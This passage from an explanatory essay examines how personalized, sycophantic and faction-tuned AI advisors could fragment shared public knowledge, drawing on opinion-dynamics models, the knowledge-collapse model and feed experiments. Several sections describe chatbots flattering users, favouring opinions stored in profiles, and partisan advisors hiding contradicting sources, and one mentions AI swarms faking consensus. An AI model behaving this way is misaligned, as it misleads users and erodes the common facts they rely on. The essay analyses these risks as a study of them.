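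Independence is the least realistic assumption, even without AI, because people read the same news and talk to the same friends. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that coordinated AI accounts could make one operator's opinion look like the separate conclusions of thousands of people. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI writes all or part of about 9% of published US news articles, so someone who checks a chatbot against a newspaper may sometimes be consulting two similar models.

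Advisors that echo their users may also do more harm than the table suggests. In Batista and Griffiths's guessing game, people whose chatbot confirmed their guesses were less likely to discover the rule than people who saw random examples. If flattery lowered each resident's chance of being right from 60% to 55%, the majority of 101 would be right only 84% of the time. In a town of 10,001 voters, the majority would still be right almost every time, because independent errors cancel out better in a larger group. Errors from a shared advisor don't cancel out in a group of any size, so for a whole country, correlated mistakes are a bigger threat than slightly worse individual judgment.

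Echoing also affects what happens after the vote. Suppose the count is 61 to 40. A woman on the losing side who regards the other voters as independent and 60% reliable should treat each vote as multiplying the odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). The majority's lead of 21 votes then puts the odds that she was wrong at nearly 5,000 to 1. Even if her advisor had flattered her into 99% certainty, the odds against her view should be about 75 to 1.

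If she thinks the 61 all repeated one biased advisor, their votes give her no more information than one vote would, so she has no reason to change her mind. If her own advisor encourages that suspicion, she will probably reject a result that was right. The town makes a good decision, but about 40 residents still believe it was a mistake and may try to reverse it.

### Discounting evidence from people who disagree

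People also share their evidence with one another. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated groups of 2 to 20 researchers who had to choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is better, but nobody is sure of that. Each researcher starts with a random credence, the probability she gives to B being better. She tests B only if that probability is above one half, and everyone sees every result.

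If the researchers trusted one another's results completely, they always reached a consensus, usually the right one. O'Connor and Weatherall then made them doubt results from colleagues who disagreed with them. In one version, the probability that a researcher gives to a colleague's result being genuine is

P(genuine) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

Here d is the distance between the two researchers' credences, m is how quickly distrust grows with distance, and p is how likely she thought the result was before hearing of it. She averages what she would believe if the result were genuine and what she would believe if it were not, weighted by how likely she now thinks it is to be genuine. If m is 2, she ignores anyone whose credence differs from hers by at least 0.5.

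For example, suppose two researchers have credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The first tests B ten times, sees it work seven times, and moves up to 0.88. The second partly distrusts her and moves only to 0.45. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second researcher will trust the next result even less.

Across all the settings the researchers tried, 50% of the simulations ended in stable disagreement, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. They caution against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings. With mild distrust (m = 1), the groups always agreed eventually but typically took two or three times as long. Stronger distrust left more people with the false belief on average.

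These researchers all had the same evidence and the same goals, so giving everyone the same facts may not be enough to produce agreement. The model contains no AI advisors, but it suggests that an advisor that pushes two people's beliefs apart also gives each of them a reason to discount what the other says next. An advisor that moves their beliefs closer together, as the ordinary chatbot did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, might make them more willing to listen to each other.

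Distrust can also spread between subjects. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to people who hold several beliefs and judge one another's reliability by how similar those beliefs are. They split into factions whose members agree on many unrelated questions. Someone who disagrees with her neighbor about vaccines may also doubt his figures on car theft.

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral party to review the evidence, because each side may trust someone who disagrees with it less than its opponents do. An AI assistant could do this if both sides regarded it as neutral. In an experiment by Renault and his coauthors, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to verdicts from Grok but not to those from Perplexity, which suggests that the choice of assistant matters.

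### The value of temporary disagreement

Agreement can also come too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954, a respected American specialist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species clearly. For more than 20 years, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, although a Greek doctor was successfully treating patients with antibiotics. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria do cause most ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize.

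In Zollman's simulations, researchers who saw only some of one another's results were slower to agree but more often right, because somebody kept testing the less popular theory. Very strong initial opinions had a similar benefit. But researchers who both saw few of one another's results and held extreme opinions never reached agreement, so disagreement helps only if evidence eventually resolves it.

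A single AI advisor that told every doctor in 1960 that acid causes ulcers would have reinforced the mistake, while several independent advisors could have kept some doctors considering the bacterial explanation. Variety among sycophantic or factional advisors is less useful, because they tend to limit the opposing evidence people see and make them surer of their views. In Zollman's model, that combination prevented agreement. Delaying agreement also helps most with hard scientific questions, and has no benefit for a question like how many murders a city's police recorded.

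### Answers that nobody else can see

Evidence can correct a mistake only if someone who knows better sees the mistake. Silvia Milano, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Christopher Russell made this argument about targeted advertising in their 2021 paper *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. When a company shows everyone the same advertisement, a person who recognizes it as misleading can complain on behalf of those who don't. When the company shows each person a different advertisement, nobody knows what others have seen, so people can't tell whether their own is unusual. Regulators that rely on complaints may never hear about the problem.

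Suppose one reader in 1,000 knows enough to recognize a false murder count. If a newspaper with 50,000 readers prints a false count, about 50 of them will notice, and a single correction can reach everyone. If an AI advisor gives each of 50,000 people a different false count, about 50 will still notice, but each will correct only the one they received, leaving about 49,950 uncorrected.

This problem can arise even if tailored answers are no more often false than other answers. The newspaper and the advisor in the example are equally inaccurate and differ only in how many people a correction reaches. True but selective answers are even harder to contest, because the woman who heard only about car thefts has no reason to object until she learns that her neighbor heard only about murders.

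The argument is in some respects weaker for AI advisors than for advertising. A user can ask a follow-up question, compare a second assistant or post a screenshot, and researchers can pose as users with different politics. But someone must first suspect a problem, and an audit of famous controversies can't show what an assistant told a particular user about her local school board.

### Good personal advice and a shrinking common stock

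Even accurate, honest advice could weaken shared knowledge if it discourages people from finding things out for themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this possibility. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. People learn both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who fixes an unusual bug can also post the solution for others. But she gains little from posting it, and she has less to post if an AI agent fixes the bug for her.

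The model measures public knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's shared estimates are more accurate. From one period to the next, it changes according to the formula

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool. Σ² is how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. If Σ² is 0.1, public knowledge settles at about 3.6 when people's combined contribution, λIe, is 2, and at about 2.7 when the contribution falls to 1.

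The model represents fragmentation as a lower I. People live on "islands" and share general knowledge only with others on their own island. Splitting an island into two equal halves that ignore each other's findings halves I, so at first it does the same damage as halving everyone's effort. The damage then grows because people's own efforts are less useful when they have less general knowledge, which gives them less reason to learn.

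Whether public knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4%, a sufficiently accurate AI advisor can drive public knowledge toward zero. If people respond less strongly, better personal advice still reduces public knowledge but doesn't make it collapse. In both cases, improving the advisor can make people better off up to a point, after which further improvement makes them worse off. Larger islands can tolerate more accurate advisors, though the benefit of size grows slowly.

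There is some evidence of the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for help. Other research found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, puts the decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow at 25%. This decline doesn't show that programmers know less, because some of the missing questions may have been ones that the site had already answered many times.

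Two further objections in the critique are that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to incentives, and that the basic model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar relax that assumption in an extension where AI can generate some knowledge but can't fully replace human effort. Public knowledge can still fall sharply in this version, but not to zero. The second objection is strongest for science, where AI already helps researchers design proteins, and weaker for local public facts. An AI advisor can't tell residents how many murders their city had unless someone investigates the deaths and keeps a record.

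A summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the proposed remedy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and argues instead for better ways of collecting and checking human knowledge. The paper's model also supports that alternative, because in the model, pooling knowledge more widely always makes people better off.

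### One general advisor or several specialists

Wider pooling creates its own problem when an AI system learns from people who have already learned from it. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modeled a population in which people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's beliefs, and people then include its answer in their average. When the system retrains quickly, it increasingly trains on opinions it helped create. If members of a majority group mostly listen to each other, their views can count twice, once in conversation and again in the AI's answer.

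The study found that when an AI system is retrained faster than a certain speed, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves people's beliefs across a range of plausible societies. Separate systems, each trained on data from people who knew about a particular topic, did improve beliefs. Replacing these systems with a single general one made beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

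This is an argument for advisors that differ by subject, such as a medical advisor that learns mainly from doctors, but not for advisors that differ by party, since a party's members are not the best-informed people on every subject. The model also can't represent lasting factions, because everyone in it eventually comes to believe the same thing. The risk it describes is that this shared belief will be less accurate than what people could have worked out together.

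### How personalization, sycophancy and faction tuning combine

Personalization, sycophancy and faction tuning could do more damage together than separately. Personalization gives an advisor information about the user's views, and sycophancy leads it to agree with them. If advisors are also tuned to different factions, users no longer get a common answer that might have corrected them.

The man in the earlier example has a profile that describes him as "skeptical of police statistics" because of a passing complaint. If his assistant isn't sycophantic, the note does little harm. It might lead the assistant to explain how the police count murders, but the assistant would still give the same figure. A sycophantic assistant without a profile can agree only with opinions he expresses in the current conversation. If it also has his profile, it can answer a neutral question in a way that favors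 an opinion he gave three months earlier.

He may then tell his neighbor that the police are hiding murders. She shows him the health department's count, which nearly matches the police figure. If he is now surer of his view, he may discount her evidence, as the simulated researchers did. He could still check with another mainstream assistant, which would probably give them both the same answer on most settled facts. But if he checks with his party's advisor, and its operator has excluded the health department as a source, it won't show him the count that contradicts him.

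Researchers have tested only parts of this sequence. The studies of profiles and memories combined personalization with sycophancy, but they did not test whether the models' answers changed what users believed. Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's choices, but their chatbot had only each participant's leaning, not a long-term profile. In the study by He and colleagues, people could choose a faction-tuned advisor, but both bots were usually accurate. Törnberg and colleagues trained single models to answer each party differently, but their users were simulated.

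No published experiment seems to have tested all three steps together on people. None seems to have let people with different advisors argue afterward and measured whether the group reached the right answer, either. The combined mechanism is therefore plausible but unproven. Each step also depends on the one before it. If profiles make advisors only slightly more likely to agree with users, and that agreement only slightly changes users' beliefs, few people will come to distrust their neighbors' evidence.

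### Exposure did not predict polarization on Facebook

One-sided information does not necessarily change people's opinions. In a 2023 paper in Nature, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American Facebook user received just over half of what they saw there from like-minded friends, pages and groups. During the 2020 US election, the researchers reduced this content by about a third for three months for some of the 23,377 users in their experiment. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including how extreme users' opinions were, how they felt about the other party and whether they believed false claims.

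In related experiments published in Science, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed and removed reshared posts from other users' feeds. Neither change significantly affected polarization. Removing reshared posts did make people less knowledgeable about the news, apparently because they saw less of it. A study that measured only polarization would have missed this effect, even though factual knowledge is closer than polarization to what a shared baseline requires.

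In an earlier example, Russia's Internet Research Agency posted propaganda on Twitter during the 2016 campaign. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Total views were a poor guide to the propaganda's influence.

These results don't prove that feeds are harmless. Three months is short compared with a decade of using Facebook. The participants' friends were also still using the normal feed, and an experiment that changes the feed for a few people can't detect effects that appear only when it changes for everybody. Critics pointed out in 2024 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the feed used for comparison was not entirely typical.

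AI advisors may also influence people more than feeds do, because they answer questions and respond to objections. A single conversation in the conspiracy experiments had much larger effects than three months of altered feeds had in the Facebook research. But an audit showing that an assistant gives Republicans and Democrats different sources can't establish that their beliefs have moved apart.

### Tools for restoring common ground

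Researchers have also used chatbots to improve relations between political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 3,960 American partisans. They instructed a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party, and participants asked it about environmental policy or immigration.

People disliked talking about politics with a chatbot much less than with a real opponent. Participants chose between a three-minute political conversation and some time spent reflecting on their own death. The average participant found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of reflection if the partner was human, but 5.06 minutes if it was a chatbot.

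In one experiment, 500 participants talked to the chatbot for ten minutes. Their warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and their estimates of its members' environmental attitudes became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. Democrats learned more, mainly because their initial estimates were badly wrong. They thought the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican moderately supported it. This experiment had no control group, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the increase in warmth, which the researchers confirmed in controlled experiments.

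The chatbots expressed more extreme views than the real partisans they represented. They still helped because they were closer to those partisans' actual views than many participants' own guesses were. A party could use similar partisan personas in its own advisor, but the researchers showed these to the other side and told participants to learn from them.

A conversation about immigration also made people somewhat more willing to talk to a real political opponent. Given a choice between a three-minute conversation with someone from the other party and reflecting on death, 67% of those who had talked to the political chatbot chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. In a separate experiment with Democrats, the chatbot raised warmth by 9.75 points immediately after the conversation, but the effect shrank to a statistically insignificant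 1.03 points a week later. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people could repeat the conversations, but they have not tested whether this would prolong the effect.

Synthetic contact is still private, whereas the Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, gives opponents a text they can examine together. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. One language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a statement that should have broad support, then revises it after members criticize it.

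Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain and reported the results in Science in 2024. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were members of the public, so this doesn't show that the system would outperform professionals. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the discussions.

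The Habermas Machine uses personalization to find a statement that different people can accept, then shows everyone the same statement. This avoids the problem that Milano and her coauthors describe, because any member can object to the statement and the others can see what that member is objecting to. But the system doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group believed that their city had 148 murders when it had 212, the system could help them agree on a police budget based on the wrong number.
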